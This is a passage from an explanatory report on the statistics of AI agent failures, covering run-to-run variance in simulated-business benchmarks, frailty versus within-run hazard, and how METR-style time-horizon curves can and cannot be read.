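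Pan and colleagues call this 0.626 the reliability of a single run. Their simpler split of 64.8% and 35.2% leaves out the subtraction. Averaging over k runs divides the run variance by k, so the reliability rises to 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten. They also repeatedly divided each model's ten runs into two random halves and ranked the models in each half. The same three models ranked highest in both halves 98.7% of the time.

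Averages can be reliable even when single runs vary widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest mean, but if results follow a bell curve, one of its runs would beat one of GPT-5.6 Sol's only about six times in ten. The 37% also depends on which models are in the pool. If the weakest five were removed, the remaining models would be more alike, so runs would account for a larger share of the variance even though no run had changed.

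The ratios in the fourth column cannot be compared with the spread ratio for failure times, which is 1 when all runs share one constant hazard, because failure times start at zero while the zero point for money is a matter of choice. For Opus 4.8, the standard deviation is 0.39 times the mean net worth but 2.6 times the mean profit. A small early difference in money can also become a large final one because, as Pan and colleagues point out, early decisions change the capital, stock and opportunities available later. They used only one world, so their results cannot show how much of a model's lead comes from suiting that world, and they leave that question open.

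Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, tested 18 models, five times each, on running up to four online stores for 365 simulated days with a starting balance of ¥100,000. All runs used the same simulated world. Fixed rules decide what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. In both versions of Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers, so the same request can get different offers in different runs. Fan and colleagues conclude that differences in outcome come from the agents. This is nearly right, but the wording of a supplier's message still varies, and an agent may react to it.

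The same calculation on their published means and standard deviations gives a single-run reliability of about 0.69, close to the figure for Business Arena. But one model, GPT-5.5, accounts for more than half of the run variance across all 18 models. It averaged ¥702,000 with a sample standard deviation of ¥689,000, because two of its five runs went bankrupt. If those two ended with about nothing, the other three averaged ¥1.17 million, and the gap between bankrupt and surviving runs accounts for nearly 90% of the model's variance. In Business Arena, the same model had the smallest spread of all 15 models and never lost money. How much an agent's runs differ therefore depends on the simulation, and a figure from one can't be assumed to hold in another.

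Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt: four of Qwen3.5-Plus's five, and two each for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both GPT-5.5 bankruptcies happened on day 17, so its five runs had a pooled hazard of about 0.024 failures per run per day up to then (two failures in 85 days of running time). The other three runs each lasted another 348 days, a total of 1,044 days, without a failure. Placing the boundary at day 17 after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast, but early failures followed by none are a familiar pattern.

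The two bankrupt runs may have been fragile from the start, but the simulation also makes the first weeks dangerous for every run. Agents pay for stock immediately, while money from sales spends nine days in escrow. No run had any cash to withdraw before day 15, and 49 of the 90 runs had their lowest bank balance in January. An agent that gets through this period has an income, so its risk of bankruptcy drops even if it has learned nothing, which would be a real fall in the within-run hazard. The bankruptcy date also lags the start of the money trouble. The simulation ends a run only after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, so the two runs had been short of money since day 8.

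Fan and colleagues also found that the choice of shipping speed varies between runs of the same model and persists within them, as frailty would. Of the 88 runs that sold anything, 72 sent at least 98% of their shipments at one speed, fast or standard. For nine models, the share of fast shipments differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs. Whether the choice of speed made any run more likely to fail is a separate question about causes.

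### Repeated runs and several worlds

*KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) varied the simulated world between each model's runs. It simulated an Indian neighbourhood shop for 30 days, with one model playing the manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper. Four models each attempted the same three worlds, once per world. The table shows the profits in rupees.

| Model | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Mean |
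|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3,829 | 28,540 | 8,681 | 13,683 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37,226 | −40,762 | −7,656 | −3,730 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −143,967 | −256,772 | −179,495 | −193,411 |
| LFM2.5-8B | −120,840 | −138,379 | −120,443 | −126,554 |

Gemma's results span 78,000 rupees, and Churiwal and colleagues conclude that the month a model faces matters as much as the model. Their data cannot establish this, because each model attempted each month only once. Gemma's poor result in world 1 may be due to the difficulty of that world or to a bad run that could have happened in any world.

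World 1 was the worst for three models and the best for Qwen. Churiwal and colleagues' rule-based baseline earned 106,825 rupees there, slightly more than its average of about 101,700 in the other two worlds, so World 1 was not uniformly hard. About 41% of the variation within models follows a pattern common to all four. With three worlds and four models, chance would produce 25% on average, so the evidence for a world effect is weak.

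*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because the researchers repeated one of their worlds. Eight companies, each run by a different agent, compete in the same market for 500 simulated days. In one line-up, language models ran all eight companies, and in each of eight others, a fixed set of rules replaced one of the models. The researchers ran all nine line-ups with three world seeds, then twice more with seed 11.

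The table shows each agent's average gain or loss over its eight line-ups, in thousands of dollars. The last column is derived from the published overall means.

| Agent | Seed 11, first time | Seed 11, second time | Seed 11, third time | Average of the other two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 55 | 105 | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 17 | 67 | 104 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | −20 | 26 | −52 | 22 |
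| Fixed rules | −62 | −55 | −50 | −40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −106 | −79 | −149 | −119 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −153 | −97 | −136 | −103 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −128 | −149 | −140 | −175 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −318 | −176 | −195 | −312 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −431 | −435 | −460 | −437 |

Repeating the same world often changed an agent's result as much as moving to other worlds did. Claude Sonnet 5 lost $318,000 on its first attempt at the first world (seed 11), but only $176,000 and $195,000 when it repeated that world. Its average loss in the other two worlds was $312,000. For five of the nine agents, the average for the other two worlds lies within the range of the three attempts at seed 11. The fixed rules serve as a control because their policy never changes. Their results varied by only $12,000 between attempts, and that variation came from the competitors' actions.

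Competition also makes these data harder to use for survival analysis. Across the three seeds, 16 of 216 companies went bankrupt, nine of them run by Doubao Seed 1.8. But eight companies share each market, and when one cuts its prices or closes, the others gain or lose customers. The companies are spread over only 27 separate markets, so treating them as 216 independent runs would make any estimate look more precise than it is. Yan and colleagues contrast such shared markets with simulations of sustained business operation, among which they include Vending-Bench and EnterpriseArena, a 2026 benchmark of how agents allocate a company's resources over a long period.

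### Variance of pass or fail results

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing that would take a human from less than five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times under each of two set-ups, which produced 23,392 completed attempts. To measure how variation changes with task length, they divided the variance of success rates across long tasks (30 to 120 minutes) by the variance across short ones (up to five minutes). The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for mid-tier ones.

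One might read a ratio of 2.37 as evidence that runs of strong models diverge on long tasks. But the ratio can be that high even if all runs are alike. A result that is either pass or fail, with success probability p, has a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. Suppose every run has the same chance on every task of a given length, and that chance falls from 88% on short tasks to 50% on long ones. The variance then rises from 0.106 to 0.25, a ratio of 2.37. (Averaging over three attempts divides both variances by three, which leaves the ratio unchanged.)

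A fall from 73% to 50% gives a ratio of 1.27, and a fall from 50% to 10% gives 0.36. A strong model will therefore tend to have a higher ratio than a weak one because its success rate on short tasks is close to 100% and has room to fall towards 50%. Khanal and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability rather than instability, which fits this arithmetic. Their theoretical argument also implies that if each step of a task has a small independent chance of failure, the variance rises with the length of the task and then falls, peaking at the half-life for a pass-or-fail result.

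Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the variance across tasks also includes task frailty, which is unrelated to differences between runs. Repeating one task removes this problem but leaves a worse one, because the success rate on a single task can't show how frailty varies between runs. If 100 runs each have an even chance of success, about 50 will pass. If 50 runs are certain to pass from the start and the other 50 are certain to fail, 50 will also pass.

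A score for partial completion is more informative because it can distinguish an agent that almost finished from one that broke down immediately. Khanal and colleagues use such a score, which falls from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. It still measures how far a run got rather than when it failed.

### Final wealth, failure times and the number of runs

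Most of the simulations above are scored by final wealth, which can be a poor guide to failure. The Sonnet run that sold nothing ended with $476, while GPT-4o's runs averaged $335 and 258 items sold. In KiranaBench, LFM2.5 gave up and spent most of the later days going home at opening time, but it would rank above gpt-oss by profit because gpt-oss kept trading and lost far more money.

Failure dates are scarcer. Vending-Bench gives an average for each model, E-Commerce Bench gives dates for a few of its bankruptcies, and CEO Arena marks bankruptcies on its graphs of the companies' cash. A bankruptcy can also come long after an agent has stopped working.

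Five runs per model are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, even with complete dates. If two out of five runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 5% to 85%. Even with no failures in five runs, the true rate could be as high as 52%. Most models in E-Commerce Bench had no bankruptcies, but this does not show that all their runs are robust.

Suppose a share p of runs is fragile, all with the same hazard, and the others never fail. The frailty variance v is then (1 − p)/p. If all the fragile runs fail before the simulation ends, p is the failure rate, and two failures in five runs give an estimate of 1.5 for v. But the confidence interval for p corresponds to values of v from about 0.2 to 18, which range from fairly similar runs to a few runs carrying almost all the risk. With 40 failures in 100 runs, the estimate would be the same, but the interval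 would be about 1.0 to 2.3. Even these intervals assume that the shape of the frailty distribution is known, which in practice it isn't.

Standard deviations from a few runs are also imprecise. If results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation may be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value calculated from five runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times the value from ten. Estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly fifty runs, and more if a few extreme results dominate. Backlund and Petersson ran into this problem when they raised GPT-4o mini's starting balance to $2,500. Sales increased slightly, but the five runs varied too much to support a clear conclusion.

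A researcher who wants to estimate frailty should run one model many times, with at least two runs in each of several worlds, rather than run many models a few times each. The published data should include each run's world seed, the date and type of any failure, and the date of and reason for any cut-off.

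## Finding what makes one run robust and another fragile

Runs of one agent may start out identical, unlike aircraft, people or mortgages, which already differ when observation begins. If ten runs start with the same model, prompt and simulated world, no observer could tell on day 0 which of them is fragile, because any differences between them can only develop later.

By the slope formula, selection lowers a pooled hazard at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among surviving runs. For identical copies, that variance starts at zero, so selection has no effect until the runs' hazards differ. Anyone who attributes a falling failure rate to frailty therefore has to say what made the hazards differ, and how early.

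Wang and colleagues give a formula that helps here. Let λ_t be the probability that a run fails at step t if it has not failed before. The share of runs that survive N steps is then

S_N = (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_N).

Here λ_t is an average over all the histories that have survived to step t, so it is the step-by-step version of the pooled hazard. Each run also has its own hazard, λ_t(H), which depends on the task, any safeguards, and H, the run's history so far. Two runs with the same task, safeguards and history have the same hazard. Among copies of one agent, frailty can therefore only be the part of a run's history that still affects its chances of failing.

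### Random sampling of words

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much runs differ. They tested three open models with two scaffolds (the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten rounds, depending on the combination.

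These gaps are small partly because each score averages 500 results. The model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of tasks in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between rounds. If every task had the same 31.4% chance of being solved, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The observed variance is about a quarter of what it would be in that case, so about a quarter of the variance in a single pass-or-fail result comes from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest comes from differences between tasks. Part of that quarter may be frailty, and part may be luck at the last step.

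The texts of two runs differ almost from the start. For DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, the median first difference came at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through the run. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens before one proposed to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

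Any two runs with different outcomes must diverge somewhere, so the wording at that point in the example may not have affected the result. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) provides a better test. In its data set, 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times, and in 515 combinations of model and task the same model both succeeded and failed. Within these combinations, runs that started with a less common choice of tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, which is no different from chance. The early divergence apparently did not change a run's chance of success.

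Some differences between runs are only in the order of actions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which compares 15 agents on two benchmarks, scores the similarity of an agent's runs, with a maximum of 1. Agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of action types they use and 0.58 to 0.78 for the sequence. A change in order can be harmless when an agent is reading two files, but costly when it pays for stock before checking the price.

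### Numerical differences between servers

In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, identical runs produced different text even at temperature 0, where tokens aren't sampled at random and the text should be the same. DeepSWE-preview's runs diverged after a median of 56 tokens instead of 5, and the scores varied between rounds about as much as at the higher temperature. The largest gain from retrying also came at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 solved 24.9 percentage points more tasks with five attempts than with one.

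One explanation for differences between runs is rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server that handles several customers' requests together may add in a different order when demand changes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher. Bjarnason and colleagues also name the tools and the environment as possible sources, but do not measure how much each contributes.

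Rounding that changes from request to request acts like one more random draw. Rounding differences would count as frailty only if they stayed with a run, for instance because one faulty chip served the whole run. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put small faults into a model's stored parameters in 4,300 agent runs. The agents often still finished, at a higher cost, but a few faults produced meaningful errors while the agent otherwise behaved normally.

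### World seeds

World seeds are the only source so far that can separate runs on day 0. If a seed produces a world with weak demand, every run with that seed is frail from the start. This frailty is no longer hidden once a developer records the seed.

Two runs with the same seed can still have different simulated events, because some simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If one agent asks for an extra quote on day 2 and the simulator uses a random number for it, every later number goes to a different event, and the two runs have different weather from then on. Using a separate sequence for each kind of event, indexed by day, avoids this.

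### Changes between batches

Developers rarely start all their runs in the same week, and between runs a provider may update a model without changing its name, or the developers may repair their own software. Princeton lists several repairs to its software for GAIA, a set of questions that often require web research. Before the repairs, agents failed every task that involved an .xlsx spreadsheet because a software component was missing, and they could also reach a file that contained the correct answers. An analyst who pooled runs from before and after the repairs would find some unusually fragile and others unusually robust, for reasons unrelated to the agent.

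Suppose 100 runs before a repair have a constant hazard of 0.04 a day, and 100 runs after it have a constant hazard of 0.01. The pooled hazard starts at 0.025 and falls to 0.019 by day 30 and 0.014 by day 60, as it would if individual runs differed in frailty with a variance of 0.36. But a run started today has a hazard of 0.01, like every other run since the repair. If the difference were between individual runs rather than between batches, a new run could have either hazard.

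Pooling batches can distort the hazard curve even if few runs fail. Suppose the robust batch started in March, the fragile one started in August, and the records end 30 days after the August start. The pooled hazard then drops abruptly at day 30 of a run, because the cut-off censors all the remaining August runs and every later observation comes from the March batch.

Infrastructure failures can also look like an agent's weakness. In a public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that a model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 runs of one multi-agent system. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For each of these 25 runs, the collection's label names one of the agents as the cause of the failure.

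### Early decisions that persist

A chance difference in wording has a lasting effect only if it changes something the run carries forward, such as the agent's notes, strategy or capital. In Vending-Bench, a misread delivery date remained part of the agent's understanding of its business, and in Business Arena, early purchases changed what the agent could afford later. In programming tasks, the files often carry the difference forward.

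*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when such errors begin. It covers 1,794 runs by 21 combinations of model and scaffold on 89 command-line tasks, of which 1,184 failed. Two people reviewed each failed run, starting from an AI model's draft. They marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the run never recovered (median about step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (median about step 16). The runs had a median length of 27 steps.

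In one of these runs, a command to move into the project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder contained no project.

A constant error rate would explain these figures about as well as the idea that the first few steps determine whether a run goes well. The decisive error came at step 11.9 on average. If runs made such errors at a constant rate of 1 in 11.9 steps, the median would be about step 8, close to the observed 7. A run that had reached step 20 without a decisive error could then be as likely to make one at the next step as it was at step 1. Each combination also attempted each task only once, so some early errors may reflect hard tasks rather than unlucky runs.

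Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and in 71 runs it first affected the agents' plans, notes or beliefs. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An AI model identified the step where each fault entered, and no person checked a sample of its answers. In 59% of the 88 runs with a human label, the model's answer was within one step of the label. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, where the strongest of six AI judges found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

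If early events settle the outcome, it should be possible to predict early which run will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested this on pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, one failed and one successful. They measured how often a predictor gave the failed run the higher risk, where guessing gives 50%. On 80,036 programming runs by three Llama models, the figure was 52% after two turns, 54% after five and 65% after twenty. On 67,074 runs by a Qwen model, it stayed at about 50%.

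The runs may have been equally likely to succeed at that point, or they may already have differed in ways the predictors could not detect. The website example supports the second explanation, since nothing looked wrong for twenty steps. Zhao and colleagues gave an AI monitor the opening part of each run and asked whether the run was already lost. The monitor was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it caught at most 28.8% of lost runs, even though it had the task's requirements.

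Lee argues that runs fail by gradual drift. The analysis counts a tool as on the usual path if more than half of the successful runs by other model families used it. By this measure, successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task were statistically indistinguishable through the first half, and clearly different only near the end. The measure uses only tool names, so it would miss a command run in the wrong folder. Still, the result suggests that an unusual choice of tools at the start does not explain the difference between these runs.

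Lee also found that after one off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The calculation removes each run's average tendency to stray, so the increase doesn't just reflect runs that stray throughout. Still, one off-path call may not cause the next, because an agent that picks an unusual but valid method will make several unusual calls in a row.

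Even if the effect is causal, it fades quickly unless something else preserves it. If only the previous call matters, an off-path call raises the risk two calls later by 0.227², or about 5 percentage points, and three calls later by about 1 point. That is far too brief to keep a run fragile for a hundred days, so lasting fragility needs a cause that persists, such as a false note or an empty bank account.

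### Where the count begins

Suppose 1,000 identical runs each have a hazard of 0.026 a day. On day 3, each surviving run signs a long contract with a supplier. Half of the suppliers are bad and raise the hazard to 0.05 for the rest of the run, and the other half are good and lower it to 0.002. The runs are now the fragile and robust runs of the earlier calculation, and a hundred days later the pooled hazard is 0.0024.

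A developer whose records begin just after the contracts attributes the whole fall of 0.0236 to selection, because no run's hazard changes afterwards. A developer who counts from day 0 and uses Vaupel and Missov's split attributes the whole fall to changes within runs. The selection part is zero because the runs that lasted had the same hazard on day 0 as all the others. Both calculations are correct. The surviving runs did become safer on day 3, but by luck, and most of the runs that became more dangerous that day have failed.

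It also matters whether runs keep changing. In a simple model from Wang and colleagues, a run is either clean or contaminated. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails for good with probability b. The table gives the probability that a surviving run fails at its next step, with b set at 0.05. The last two rows use Wang and colleagues' values.

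| When errors can enter | Chance of recovery per step (r) | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten steps only (q = 0.10) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Every step (q = 0.03) | 0 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Every step (q = 0.03) | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the first ten steps determine each run's type. Data from step 10 onwards look like a mixture of two fixed types, and the pooled hazard falls only because of selection. In the second row, contaminated runs also leave the pool first, but new errors contaminate other runs faster than the contaminated ones leave, so the pooled hazard rises.

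When runs can recover, a contaminated run stays contaminated for only about three steps on average, so knowing that a run is contaminated at step 10 is almost useless for predicting its state at step 50. Runs that fail were fragile when they failed, but it makes little sense to call the whole run fragile. The line between selection and change within a run depends on the length of the time intervals used in the analysis.

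### Looking for causes in one's own logs

The first step is to check whether the runs began alike. Comparing the first request of each run character by character will reveal differences such as a date in the prompt, an edited instruction or a different model version. The logs should also hold each run's start time, temperature, scaffold version, world seed and reason for ending, to help separate infrastructure crashes from agent failures.

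The next step is to find where the runs diverge. Their wording will differ almost immediately, but that means little. The first difference in something that lasts, such as a saved note, a signed contract or the balance after the first week, is more useful. If frailty comes from one of these, grouping runs by it should give a flatter hazard within each group than across all runs pooled together.

Sorting runs by what the agent did can mislead, because runs that fail early have less time to do it. Suppose someone divides the ten invented runs in the first table by whether the agent ever changed its supplier, and changes tend to happen after a month. Runs A to E had all failed by day 28, so they all fall in the group that never changed, and changing supplier looks protective even if it does nothing. The remedy is to pick a date in advance, say day 10, keep only the runs still going then, sort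 them by what they had done by that date, and count only later failures. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took a related precaution. Their programming data shrank from 79,929 runs at turn 2 to 35,554 at turn 20 as short runs ended, so they also followed a fixed group that had reached turn 10.

Successful runs belong in the comparison too. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so an error in a failed run's log does not by itself explain the failure. The bigger difference was that 92% of successful runs reacted to an error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

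Plotting failures against both calendar date and run age can reveal a batch effect. A change at the provider affects runs of every age on the same day, whereas a higher risk of failure in the first month affects each run at the same age. Princeton recommends repeating evaluations at regular intervals to catch silent degradation, which a developer can do by rerunning a small fixed set of tasks every week. When comparing two versions of an agent, alternating their start dates is safer than running all of one version first, which would make it impossible to separate the effect of the version from that of the week.

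## Judging a falling failure rate from one success curve

Suppose an agent attempts a large number of tasks once each, and its success rate depends on the length t of the task, in minutes, as

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/50).

The agent completes 83% of 10-minute tasks, 50% of 50-minute tasks and 20% of 200-minute tasks. The curve's pooled hazard at t minutes is 1/(50 + t), which falls from 0.02 per minute at the start to 0.004 per minute at minute 200.

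At least two kinds of agent would produce this curve. A *settling agent* finds all tasks equally hard, minute for minute, and its hazard within every task falls as 1/(50 + t), perhaps because it understands the task better as it goes on. A *steady agent* gets neither better nor worse during a task, but some tasks suit it and others don't. Each task has its own constant hazard λ, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02, so many tasks have a hazard near zero and a few have a very high one. The steady agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), and the average over all tasks is

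∫ 50e^(−50λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 50/(50 + t) = 1/(1 + t/50).

This is gamma frailty with a mean rate of 0.02 and a variance v of 1, applied to tasks in place of runs.

More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two agents, because it only makes the estimate of S(t) more precise, and both agents have the same S(t). Each agent passes a task of length t with probability S(t), and results on different tasks are independent, so any list of results, however long, is equally likely from either agent. Knowing the minute of each failure wouldn't help, because the curve also determines how many failures to expect in each minute.

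### From a constant hazard to a falling one

METR's time-horizon data come close to this situation. METR gives a model a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, records whether each attempt succeeds, and relates the success rate to the time people need for the task. It fits a log-logistic curve,

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and the slope β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. The curve of the settling and steady agents has h = 50 and β = 1. METR repeats most tasks several times, but the curve only describes how the average success rate changes with length.

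When Ord proposed a constant hazard in 2025, he drew exponential curves over METR's for six models and judged that they fitted about as well, with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The log-logistic curve through the same two figures has β = 1.01. It is almost exactly the curve of the settling and steady agents, with 59 minutes in place of 50, so either kind of agent could have produced it. Ord allows for this in a footnote on averaging over tasks, where he writes that every task could have a constant hazard even if the pooled curve doesn't show it.

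In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) published a formal comparison of the kind Ord had called for. He fitted a Weibull curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where s is a time scale and κ is the shape of the fitted curve. (The letter k will stand for the shape of the hazard within a single task, which may be different.) Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for people: about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. At a shape of 0.6, the pooled hazard falls by about a quarter each time the task length doubles, and at 0.37 by about a third. He concluded that models do not accumulate errors and "get better over time", and that a person who survives the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later. The Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's, winning for seven models and losing for seven. Hamilton also warned that task difficulty and human time are basically the same thing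 in these data, because the two are so strongly correlated.

After seeing the fits, Ord wrote in February 2026 that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all, and that their hazards decline systematically as a task goes on. He gave little weight to the fit itself, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved over the years. He did not return to his earlier point about averaging over tasks.

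The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all attempted the same tasks. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, every model's curve becomes shallower and every κ drops. In that case, the fourteen low values are closer to one observation about the task set than to fourteen about agents. The clustering around 0.6 also fits this explanation, since the task set stays the same while the models change. In the web version of his 2025 essay, Ord notes that dividing the hazard by the same factor at every moment stretches the curve without changing its shape. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, so newer models had longer curves of much the same shape. A weakness common to all language models could also keep the shape constant, so this regularity doesn't show which explanation is right.

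The human value of 0.37 is even harder to interpret. People's success rate was still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard predicted about 6%. But their curve mixes people of different skill as well as tasks of different difficulty, so selection should flatten it more than if only the tasks differed.

### How much a single curve rules out

Zhao answers Hamilton and Ord with a model in which each task has a frailty Z and the agent completes it with probability

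p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k).

Again, k below 1 means a falling hazard and k above 1 means a rising one. Frailty can have any distribution, as long as that distribution is the same for short and long tasks. The pooled curve S(t) is the average of p over all tasks of length t.

Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from tasks with a within-task shape k if and only if k ≥ β. For a Weibull curve with shape κ, the condition is k ≥ κ. Averaging over unequal tasks can make a curve shallower but never steeper, so the individual tasks' curves must be at least as steep as the pooled one and can be steeper by any amount. Hamilton's κ of 0.6 therefore rules out only shapes below 0.6 and is compatible with k = 1, a constant hazard in every task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but unequal hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, the fitted shape was 0.53.

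The pooled curve is even compatible with an agent that deteriorates. A *tiring agent* has k = 2, so its hazard in each task grows in proportion to the time spent on that task. If its tasks are unequal enough, it can have exactly the same pooled curve as the settling and steady agents. The table shows how a fifty-minute task would go for each agent.

| Agent | Hazard within each task | Average success rate at 50 minutes | Tasks with a success chance above 90% | Tasks with a success chance below 10% |
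|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | falls | 50% | none | none |
| Steady | constant | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Tiring | rises | 50% | 28% | 32% |

The settling agent has a 50% chance of success on every fifty-minute task. The tiring agent is almost certain either to succeed or to fail on most of these tasks. One attempt at each task can't reveal this difference, but Zhao shows that repeated attempts at the same task can.

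The settling agent's hazard, 1/(50 + t), falls over time but is not a Weibull hazard, so the agent is outside Zhao's model. Its curve has β = 1, which only constant or rising hazards could produce within the model. The bound therefore depends on which hazard shapes are allowed within a task, and allowing more shapes leaves even more possibilities open.

A success curve can still rule out some explanations. For a log-logistic curve with shape parameter β, the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), so β is above 1 exactly when this ratio is above one quarter. When β is above 1, the pooled hazard rises at first. No mixture of constant hazards can produce that rise, so the hazard must rise within at least some tasks.

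In practice, the estimate of β is too unstable for this check to settle much. Zhao's slopes for GPT-5 imply a ratio of 0.29 in METR's first data release (170 tasks) and 0.17 in the second (228 tasks), so its curve rules out constant hazards in one release and allows them in the other. β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models in the first release and 1 of 20 in the second. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for these slopes.

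### Human minutes and the prefix assumption

The time in all these curves is the time a person would need to do the task. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a note by a main author of the original time-horizon paper, warning that a time horizon measures an amount of human labour, not how long an AI can work independently. Ord's half-life also counts human working time, and METR's fit does not use the time the model takes. An agent might complete a four-hour task in twenty minutes, or fail it within the first two minutes.

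METR's curves therefore don't show when during an attempt an agent went wrong. The claim that the hazard falls "as the task goes on" comes from comparing an agent's results on short tasks with its results on different, longer ones. Inferring a hazard from that comparison requires Zhao's prefix assumption, that a four-hour task behaves like a half-hour task that continues for another three and a half hours. If the half-hour tasks are mostly small bug fixes and the four-hour tasks mostly involve training a machine-learning model, the curve compares two kinds of work. Without the prefix assumption, k describes only how fast tasks get harder as the time people need for them increases.

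A few long tasks of one kind can strongly affect the far end of the curve. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research tasks. Leaving out the published tasks cuts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on RE-Bench. It succeeded every time on one of those tasks, which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Because the suite's longest tasks include several that suit Opus 4.6, someone who read the full curve as a hazard would wrongly conclude that the model becomes more reliable late in a task.

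These curves also pool different tasks rather than repeated runs of one task, so a falling hazard in METR's data is no reason for an operator to prefer an old run to a new one.

### Hidden differences in difficulty

Several statisticians have used item response theory to try to estimate how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Examiners developed the theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here, models take the place of students and tasks take the place of questions.

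Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, models each task's difficulty as depending on how long it takes humans, plus a random deviation specific to that task. He calculates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 21.1 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, which may be much harder than its length suggests.

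With METR's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the ratio for a typical task is 0.36, close to the 0.32 that a constant hazard implies. The ratio for a random task is about 0.01, which would look like a very steeply falling hazard. By Moss's estimates, most of the apparent decline comes from differences between tasks.

The size of this gap is disputed. Moss had described METR's published 80% horizons as figures for a typical task. METR researchers replied under the post that their curve comes closer to the figure for a random task, because the fit uses every attempt at tasks of a given length. Moss withdrew his description but doubted that the curve gives the figure for a random task either. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, suggested that Moss had overestimated the differences in difficulty. Some of METR's task lengths are guesses, and Moss's model would count a bad guess as an unusually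 hard or easy task. Barry's model used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Both models allow for hidden differences between tasks but give different estimates of their size.

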